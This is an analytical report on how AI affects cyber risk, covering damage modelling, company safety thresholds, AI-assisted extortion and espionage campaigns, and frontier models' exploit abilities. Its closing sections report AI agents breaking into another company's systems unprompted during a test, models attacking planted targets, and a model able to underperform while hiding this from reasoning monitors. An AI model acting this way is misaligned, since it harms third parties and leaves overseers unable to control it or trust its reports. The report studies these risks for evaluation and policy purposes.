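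A developer could add that everyone already knows image models can produce sexual images, so another test would reveal little, and the money might do more good if spent on better filters or hotline staff. This is a reasonable argument against repeating a test whose result is obvious, but it is weaker for a new product such as Grok's editing feature, where a test could show whether the safeguards worked and give the company a reason to delay the launch.

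Existing defences are also weak against new images because much automated detection relies on digital fingerprints to recognise copies of known abuse material. A newly generated image has no match in the database until someone has found and assessed it. By then it may have spread, and the person it depicts may already be facing blackmail or bullying.

A developer's safeguards are also more valuable when outside defences are close to their limit. If safeguards kept 50 of the 1,045 daily reports from arising, the invented unit would receive 995 and its backlog would stop growing. At a unit with plenty of spare capacity, the same safeguards would only save some staff time.

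Net-new harms also face existing defences. Police, DNA suppliers and public-health agencies already defend against bioterrorism, yet the large developers still test for that risk. If having defenders were enough to make a risk a low priority, biological weapons would be a low priority too. Evaluators need to know how much more the defenders can handle, and how much harm occurs before they can act.

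Testing for child abuse imagery faces its own legal obstacle, because making such an image is a crime even for a tester with good intentions. The British government has announced plans to let designated authorities test whether models can produce it. The IWF welcomes the plans but notes that no British law requires companies to test their systems before release or share the results.

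## Estimating AI's effect in nine cyberattack scenarios

Counts of fraud losses and abuse reports don't show how much of the harm AI caused. Risk modellers try to work out AI's share by comparing an attack's estimated yearly damage with and without AI. They have made the most progress on cybercrime, which happens often enough to leave records.

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which estimates AI's effect on nine kinds of cyberattack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to express companies' capability thresholds in dollars of harm.

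### Nine attacks in a world without AI

SaferAI defined each scenario by its attacker, target and method. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top hacking unit of a leading state.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated yearly damage with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing, then altering a genuine invoice | Up, by more than in any other scenario |
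| One to three people | Stealing data with bought passwords, then extortion | Up |
| One to three people | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Flooding a company's systems with traffic | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against a large company | Down |
| State-level team | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Up |
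| State-level team | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Up |
| Leading state's top unit | Stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer | Down |

The team favoured realistic attacks that had often happened before, and kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This selection makes it less surprising to find that AI adds risk in most of the scenarios.

For each scenario, the team first estimated the damage if AI gave attackers no real help, and even this took a lot of guesswork. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the team needed the number of gangs that carry out this exact attack. It started with roughly 700 affiliates, the criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. It assumed that 200 of them were gangs of about ten people and that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size. Of the remaining 80, it assumed that 40% both stole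 and locked files, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. That left about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40. The team estimated that each gang made about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

Published statistics were little help because sources count different things. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. That would be more than 160,000 attempts for each of the roughly 3,000 people the team thought worked as affiliates. The source probably counted every malicious email or automated scan as an attempt.

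To estimate the chance of success, the team split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The attack succeeds only if every necessary step does:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ succeeds once the earlier steps have. In the small-company ransomware scenario, the baseline chances were 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining wider permissions, 65% for spreading to other machines and 80% for deploying the ransomware. At these rates, a gang completes all five steps about 11% of the time. If AI raised each chance by a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%, the gang would succeed 17.6% of the time. That is about 60% more successful attacks, though an evaluator might dismiss each improvement on its own.

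### From test scores to estimates of crime

The team then estimated how AI would change each factor. It used two benchmarks as indicators, Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Experts imagined that criminals had an AI that could solve a particular task and all easier ones, and estimated, for example, how many gangs would attack small companies.

Benchmark scores are only loosely connected to actual cybercrime. The leading system on BountyBench had solved five of 47 tasks, including some the team ranked among the hardest, but had failed easier ones. The team's conversion method treated it as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

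Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave a range with each estimate, discussed the estimates in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted to answer as, for example, a malware engineer or an intelligence analyst. One human specialist checked all the simulated answers for implausible values.

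The team compared the simulated experts with the humans on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success at each step were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the factors multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase in damage was much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large. A human panel might therefore have given much higher figures for the other eight scenarios too.

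The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities, and more so as the imagined AI became more capable. One reason is that a 60% chance can rise only to 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit. The experts also disagreed on two questions that a hacking benchmark can't settle. The first was how newcomers would get into the ransomware business. Some thought the main barrier was getting accepted by an established group. LockBit, once the most active of these groups, had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to do without a group and use old ransomware code that anyone can download. The second was whether gangs would want to launch many more attacks, since each one risks attracting attention.

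Finally, the team combined the estimates by random sampling. A computer picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible yearly losses, which showed how uncertain the experts were.

### Volume, efficacy and target uplift

The SaferAI team distinguishes three ways in which AI can help an attacker. Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attacks:

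$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{\text{attackers with AI} \times \text{attempts per attacker with AI}}{\text{attackers without AI} \times \text{attempts per attacker without AI}}$$

Efficacy uplift is the increase in the chance that an attack succeeds:

$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{\text{chance of success with AI}}{\text{chance of success without AI}}$$

Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula, so the team looked for it by comparing matched scenarios, such as the same kind of gang attacking a small company and a large one.

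Volume and efficacy uplift are forms of amplification. Target uplift comes closest to net-new harm, because an attacker may reach a victim they couldn't reach before. But the method works badly if no attacker of that kind has ever attacked such a victim. The team's example is amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of attackers is zero, so experts would have to invent an absolute number instead of adjusting a known one. The team says modellers would need a different approach for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

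### Seven rises and two falls

Estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts said this was because models could already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. The volume of attacks rose most for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords. The chance of success rose in every scenario except espionage and data theft with bought passwords.

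AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor drove the increase across all the scenarios, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI produced no clear target uplift for ransomware gangs, drawing more of them to small companies but hardly changing the number attacking large ones. Among electricity companies, the number of teams attacking large ones grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks on large companies rose by less.

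The two falls, in espionage and in ransomware against large companies, are partly a side effect of the method. The simulated experts argued that clumsy AI tools could slow or mislead skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine attacks in ten cost $1 million each and the tenth costs $20 million, for an average of $2.9 million. A simulated expert then predicts that attacks with AI will cost between $1 million and $2 million. The typical attack is now more expensive, but the average drops to about $1.5 million because the estimate leaves out the rare $20 million attack.

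The team also estimated the damage if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, and it was well above the late-2025 level. AI has since come close on Cybench, where Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% by mid-2026, but the BountyBench scores they cite were still low.

SaferAI warns against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Its models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. The team thinks the results can still help people set priorities by showing which risks are larger. But the estimates leave out rare disasters, which lowers the results for some scenarios more than others and could change their order.

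### How much cybercrime is there?

Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out that companies and governments need to know the total damage from cybercrime before they can decide whether a 10% increase or a doubling should trigger action. *Global Cybercrime Damages*, their report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

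A 10% rise would therefore cost between $10 billion and $100 billion a year. Even the top of that range is below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A doubling would meet that definition under the central estimate, but arguably not under the lowest.

According to Anterola and colleagues, the estimate combines global cybersecurity spending with a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, both scaled up to the whole world. It leaves out harder-to-measure costs such as stolen intellectual property. It also counts defence spending as damage, so the total would rise if frightened companies bought more security software, even with no change in what criminals did.

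The central figure is about 30 times the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024. The two figures cover different countries and costs, but the gap suggests that little of the harm appears in police records.

### One row of the calculation

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate what AI adds to each. Their general equation for one kind of attack is

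$$\text{added harm} = N_{\text{AI}} P_{\text{AI}} h_{\text{AI}} - N_0 P_0 h_0$$

where $N$ is attempts a year, $P$ the chance of success and $h$ the harm per success, first with AI and then without it. In practice they use a shortcut. They assume that AI creates some extra attempts, multiply those by a chance of success and a loss, and leave the existing attempts unchanged.

One row covers business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Without AI, the authors assume two million attempts a year, a success rate of 17% and a loss of $250,000 each time, which comes to $85 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it, would lead to 15% more attempts, and that 20% of the extra ones would succeed:

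$$0.15 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.20 \times \$250{,}000 = \$15 \text{ billion}$$

If existing fraudsters used the model too and their success rate also rose from 17% to 20%, they would succeed another 60,000 times and steal another $15 billion. The general equation would then give $30 billion, twice the figure the shortcut gives in the table.

The authors next multiply the added harm by a number that depends on who can use the model.

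| Who can use the model | Multiplier for this fraud | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights published | 2 | $30 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | 1 | $15 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | 0.58 | $8.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.005 | $75 million |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | About 0 |

Nobody has measured these multipliers. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameters as their own illustrative assumptions, and they chose the ten rows so that the baseline would total $500 billion. To base the multiplier for vetted users on evidence, an auditor would need to know how often criminals pass identity checks, take over legitimate accounts or trick the model into helping.

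Across all ten kinds of attack, the model adds $67.9 billion a year in harm when anyone can use it through the company's servers. About 73% of that comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, common malware and ransomware against smaller companies. The calculation doesn't include defenders' own use of AI, which might offset some of the harm. If it offset three quarters of the harm from the high-volume crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

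These figures seem to support putting amplified harms first, but the authors say common crime dominates because of a modelling choice. That choice has a large effect on the row for attacks that compromise systems on a national scale. The baseline there is 12 attempts a year, with a one-in-ten chance of success and $10 billion in damage per successful attack, or $12 billion a year. The authors assume that AI adds 2% more attempts, made by less able newcomers who succeed once in a thousand tries, so the added harm is only $2.4 million. If AI instead doubled the success rate of the elite attackers already at work, it would add $12 billion, or 5,000 times as much. Because the calculation assumes that AI barely helps the most capable attackers, it can't show that helping them would matter little.

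### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate. They would need the frequency of sophisticated modern attacks, which is close to zero, their success rate, which nobody has observed, and their death toll, which is hypothetical.

The researchers could still divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection, and look for a test of each. They found good tests of knowledge and troubleshooting, but no widely accepted way to test AI's effect on the last steps before an attack. Trials with novices cover some of the laboratory work in between. No existing test was at once hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover the whole process.

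The missing stages matter because a plot's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot needs two stages that depend on information, each with a 50% chance of success, and two that depend on physical skill, each with a 5% chance. The plot succeeds about once in 1,600 attempts. If AI made the first two stages certain to succeed, the plot would still succeed only about once in 400 attempts. AI would get perfect scores on tests of those two stages, but the tests wouldn't measure whether it was starting to help with the other two, where it could raise the plot's chance of success far more.

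Researchers can sometimes estimate AI's effect on an attack that has little precedent. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) modelled programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. They studied a few past cases, including WannaCry, and ran a small survey of security experts and forecasters. They concluded that the main obstacle for attackers was writing an exceptionally powerful exploit, code that takes control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. Evaluators can test whether a model writes such code, even though worms of this kind are rare.

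The less a scenario resembles past attacks, the harder it is to estimate AI's effect on it. In a report for GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Matthew van der Merwe considers whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, causing about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Past attacks can show how hackers get into a control system, but they are little help in estimating the chance of success on that scale.

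### Does a "measurable" criterion favour one kind of harm?

Common harms leave records, but AI's share of those harms is hard to isolate. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion is about 14% of the estimated total for cybercrime, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. Repeating the same survey every year could reveal a rise of that size, since many of its errors would stay the same, but it would not show whether AI caused the rise.

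Unprecedented harms have no such records. Evaluators can test some of the skills these harms require, but they can't check how well the tests predict real attacks. This is a serious limitation, because tests and real-world estimates can disagree even for common crimes. Anterola and colleagues multiplied SaferAI's baseline probabilities for the steps of a ransomware attack and got a success rate of about 8%, but Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues used the higher figure and left the sevenfold difference as an open question.

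OpenAI tracks a risk domain only if the risk is measurable. If "measurable" means that evaluators can test the relevant abilities, biological weapons and fraud both qualify. But tests of deception are less informative, because AI's main effect on fraud may be on how many people scammers can approach. SaferAI's experts disagreed most about quantities like this, and ability tests reveal little about them.

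If "measurable" means that evaluators can estimate the harm itself, common crimes fit the definition better, at least for total harm. Biological weapons would not meet it, and neither would some risks from AI systems themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that loss of control also has no relevant historical data. A company that applied this definition strictly would stop tracking some of the dangers that worry it most.

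OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds describe what a model can do, so the first meaning fits its framework better. That meaning favours harms for which a missing skill is the main obstacle, including many net-new harms, over harms that AI increases by lowering their cost. But evaluators can measure cost too, without waiting for crime statistics. They could run the same simulated scam with and without a model and compare the cost per victim.

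## Offensive cyber: faster crime or a new capability

In February 2026 Anthropic removed hacking from its safety framework. In September OpenAI gave one of its models the highest cyber rating in its own framework. By then both companies had built models that could find previously unknown software flaws and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The companies therefore treat hacking differently more because of how they define the risk than because of what their models can do.

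### Where companies set the threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' rules as of January 2026. Most members look for one of two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or carrying out an entire attack without human help. Nearly all treat finding zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) as a major step. They differ on whether the harm has to be new. In the table, a hardened system is a well-protected one.

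| Company | What a model must be able to do | Must the harm be new? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Only for that person |
| Google | Add expected harm "at severe scale" by helping with high-impact attacks | No |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or an expert carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | No |
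| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems unaided, or devise and carry out novel attacks | Yes |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |

Google applies the same test to hacking as to manipulation, so a flood of ordinary break-ins would count if it did enough damage. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google instead asked whether a model cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. Cost is easier to measure than damage, but a small saving on a common attack might do more harm than a huge saving on a rare one.

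OpenAI's High level covers growth in existing attacks, and its Critical level covers new routes to harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised both levels in 2025. It objected that High requires automation, although AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. It also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but a model reached it within seventeen months.

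Microsoft's top risk level covers both novices who gain an expert's abilities and experts who invent attacks, so Microsoft doesn't have to decide which is worse. Most other thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that they barely cover highly skilled, well-funded hackers, who may be able to do the most harm. The Forum doesn't settle how to compare a small gain for thousands of novices with a large gain for one attacker.

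### Anthropic drops an undecided category

Anthropic never had a formal cyber threshold. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, its 2024 policy said only that cyber operations "require significant investigation". The company was considering a model's ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic removed cyber operations from the policy in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, before it had decided on a threshold.

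Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) still has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research.

Anthropic gave no reason for dropping cyber. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that Anthropic could not meet some of its old commitments without slowing down while rivals went ahead. He adds that the prospect of a forced pause created pressure to judge that models were below the thresholds. Neither argument is specific to hacking. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic may now consider cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

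The wording of Anthropic's policy makes that plausible, because it describes catastrophic risk as the most severe harm, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A wave of hacking that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but might not meet Anthropic's. The companies could therefore disagree about whether a safety framework should cover such hacking, even if they expected the same damage.

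Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the day version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Tests then showed a large increase in the model's hacking ability, and in April Anthropic limited access to a small group of partners who would use it for defence. Anthropic says in the model's system card that it made this decision because of cyber risk and that the policy did not require it.

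Anthropic acted without a cyber threshold, but an outsider can't tell from that decision what it would do with the next model. A published threshold would at least give critics something to hold the company to. Anthropic does cover cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California law. Its threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. The law has so far kept cyber in Anthropic's formal risk assessments after the company removed it from its voluntary policy.

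### The case for calling it faster crime

Attackers often don't need to discover a new software flaw. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers got in with stolen passwords and other credentials in 22% of the breaches it studied, through software flaws in 20% and by phishing in 16%. These percentages count breaches, not money lost. Many of the flaws already had fixes. During the year, organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as remote-access equipment for employees, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

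A break-in also takes several steps, and help with one of them may not make much difference. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) builds its tests around this idea. Its researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, identified seven typical attack chains, and looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most skill, time or money. They then wrote 50 challenges to test whether AI could reduce what those stages require. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model they tested, solved 11. That score is long out of date, but the method is still useful because it tests whether AI changes the skill, time or money needed for the whole attack.

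Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours of work, including ten hours to write an exploit. If AI does that step instantly, the attack still takes 90 hours, and a gang can carry out only 11% more attacks with the same staff. To increase its output tenfold, the gang would need AI to take over 90 of the 100 hours, including the dull work of searching networks and sorting stolen files.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast this kind of change in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), which said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years, mainly by improving existing techniques. Its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), predicted more frequent and intense attacks, with skilled people still involved, and described fully automated, advanced attacks as unlikely before 2027. The prediction of more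 frequent and intense attacks has held up better than the one about automation. By September 2026 OpenAI had a model that it believed could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Two AI-run campaigns in 2025

The first well-documented campaigns in which AI did much of the hacking used familiar methods. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

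Gangs were extorting organisations this way long before they had language models. The campaign stood out because one operator could apparently do the work of a team. An evaluator could call it net new because of who could run it or what it cost, but the victims faced the same threat as those of any other extortion gang.

Three months later Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation.

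If staff time limits such a group, handing 80% of the work to AI would let it run five times as many operations, and handing over 90% would let it run ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller because people had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included invented passwords or public information presented as a secret discovery. If AI did 90% of the work but checking took as much time as the remaining 10%, the group could run only five times as many operations.

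The group relied mostly on standard security-testing tools that anyone can download. State hackers already had the skill to use them, so the campaign is a better example of AI increasing the volume of attacks than of AI providing a new capability. Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers misused, and it published few technical details that outsiders could check. The accounts also cover only the attackers it caught. Even so, they are stronger evidence than benchmark results are that AI can handle many steps of a real intrusion.

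### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

The case for a new capability rests on what the models of 2026 can do. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on one set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025, with GPT-5, to 76% in November, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI began planning as if each new model might reach the High risk level, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

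*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on Anthropic's model. It separates the ability to find a flaw from the ability to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. An attacker needs both, and announcements tend to combine them.

Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance at the second. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. Many older tests had become so easy that they no longer separated the leading models, which is one reason some observers had thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good. On harder tests the gap was wide. The table below gives the scores for the Firefox browser from *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview gained the ability to run arbitrary code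 in 72.4% of attempts.

| Test | Comparison | Anthropic's newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6: 15.2% | Mythos Preview: 84% |
| Complete attacks in simulated scenarios by the security company Irregular | Claude Opus 4.8: 16.6% | Mythos 5: 36.7% |
| Complete attacks on the harder of two simulated networks at the UK AI Security Institute | All other models tested: 0 of 10 | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |

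The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with Anthropic giving the model to partners under Project Glasswing. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits, so the partners searched much harder. An older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

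One counterexample is curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its developers had already searched the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, along with four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools at finding problems. This might mean that earlier AI was already very good, or that curl had few findable flaws left. Either would explain the many reports from other organisations only if those organisations had searched less thoroughly before.

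Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers but noted that it had not found any new classes of flaw. This matters for the distinction between new and amplified harm because the model quickly did work that only a few people could do, but those people would have recognised everything it found.

### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It rated the model Critical on 1 September.

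Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while generating far less text. During this test, it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack.

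In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them to take control of the computer running it. It also turned an ordinary user's limited access to a hardened operating system into full control.

These results fit the first half of OpenAI's definition of Critical, which concerns zero-days in many hardened systems. OpenAI has not said that Astra met the second half, which concerns novel attack strategies. Astra therefore seems to have received the "qualitatively new" label for doing what elite teams already do, but more independently and across more targets. The published examples involve browsers and one operating system, so outsiders cannot fully verify the "many". It is still a reasonable inference, because browsers and operating systems are among the most closely examined software, and a model that can break them will probably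 succeed against weaker targets.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, four days before the rating. OpenAI had already imposed most of the restrictions by then. But a company that finishes its safeguards before it announces a rating never has to halt under this rule. Karnofsky describes a similar incentive at Anthropic, where declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been very damaging.

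Astra went on general release on 3 September. OpenAI at first limited access for advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders due later. It also trained the model to refuse more often. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A determined attacker will try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including separate filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. Even so, the refusal rate is a poor guide to how safe the model is against an attacker who keeps trying.

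### Defenders have the same tools

AI also helps people find and repair flaws before anyone attacks them. But once a fix is published, attackers know where to look, so organisations have to install it before attackers can write an exploit.

Faster exploits affect organisations differently. Suppose attackers used to need five days after a fix came out to write an exploit, and now need one day.

| Invented organisation | Days to install a fix | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed with AI |
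|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 32 | 27 | 31 |
| Fast | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The slow organisation's exposure rises by 15%, while the fast one, which used to be safe from this kind of attack, becomes exposed to it. So greater speed alone can give criminals access to victims they could not reach before, much as cheaper scams can make poorer people profitable to cheat. Organisations that had been careful also lose the most advantage.

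Defenders have real advantages. They can examine their own code before they release it, and once they fix a flaw, attackers can't use it against anyone who installs the update. Palo Alto Networks, a company in Anthropic's programme, said frontier models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Curl offers some hope that a well-searched program may eventually have few serious flaws left.

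But somebody has to install every fix. Hospitals and factories may use equipment that they can't easily update or switch off, and some products no longer have a maker to repair them. AI can write a patch for a scanner faster than a hospital can arrange to stop using the scanner and install it. Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

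Giving defenders the strongest models first could give them more time to prepare. But limiting access also keeps some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out. A large company can apply for special access more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. The defenders' advantage lasts only until attackers obtain a comparable model.

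How much defences matter to an evaluator depends on how the threshold is defined. Google's threshold is based on added harm, so better defences could keep a very capable model below it. Google also cites automated defence and society's ability to adapt as reasons not to require the most expensive protection against theft of such a model. OpenAI's Critical threshold is based on what the model can do, so defences outside the model lower its rating only if they make hardened systems too difficult for it to break into.

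Meta's 2025 framework describes an outcome in which AI could find and exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". The same model might meet that description one year but not the next if defenders improved. This is a sensible way to think about harm, but it makes the label "net new" depend on how quickly defenders patch their software.

### The Hugging Face break-in

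These thresholds mostly assume that a person intends the attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models write exploits. It then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring.

Axios reported that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. This is only partly reassuring, because evaluators often need to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do, so the most dangerous period may be during testing.

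The intrusion at Hugging Face had no human attacker, so it could not have happened without AI and is literally net new. The harm was still familiar, since criminals could also have broken into the company's computers, and the damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The case fits neither OpenAI's High level, which mainly concerns people launching more attacks, nor the idea that a new capability must produce an unfamiliar kind of damage.

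OpenAI had foreseen part of the problem. It warned in its 2025 framework that a model rated High and able to act on its own for long periods might get around the barriers meant to contain it, which would leave OpenAI unable to track and control other risks. The framework did not describe agents leaving a test and breaking into another company's systems.

The usual measures of added risk work badly here. An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people who are attempting something, so it can't capture this risk, because no person was trying to break into Hugging Face. The number of attempts depends on how many tasks agents perform and how often a task leads to an attempted break-in. If that happened in one task in 100,000 and a company ran a million tasks a day (both figures are invented), there would be ten attempts a day, even if no person intended any of them. The small number of people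 who want to commit sabotage has always limited the number of attacks, but it doesn't limit attacks that agents start on their own.

OpenAI has since started to treat the model itself as a separate source of cyber risk, alongside malicious users. To test for this risk, the company gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests that imitated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

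That is a large improvement, though it doesn't show that Astra would never misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra still received flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, though about half as many as Sol. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing. A clean result on one test is weaker evidence about a model that can do this, even if it has shown little sign of doing so unprompted.

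### One domain or several?

Much of the disagreement about cyber comes from putting different activities under one name. At least four of them deserve separate answers.

| Activity | What AI changes | New or amplified? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins that use stolen passwords or old flaws | Each criminal can attack more victims | Amplified |
| Attacks on organisations that install fixes quickly | Exploits can arrive before the fixes do | An old attack that reaches new victims |
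| Finding and exploiting zero-days in hardened systems | A rare skill becomes cheaper and needs less supervision | New for most attackers, familiar to elite teams |
| Break-ins that no person ordered | An attack no longer needs an attacker | New |

Each activity also needs its own test. For ordinary break-ins, evaluators could measure the cost per victim in a simulated attack. For well-maintained targets, they could compare the time a model takes to write an exploit with the time organisations take to install a fix. Difficult exploit tests and expert assessments suit the third activity. For the fourth, evaluators need to observe how agents behave when a task is nearly impossible and an illegitimate workaround is available.

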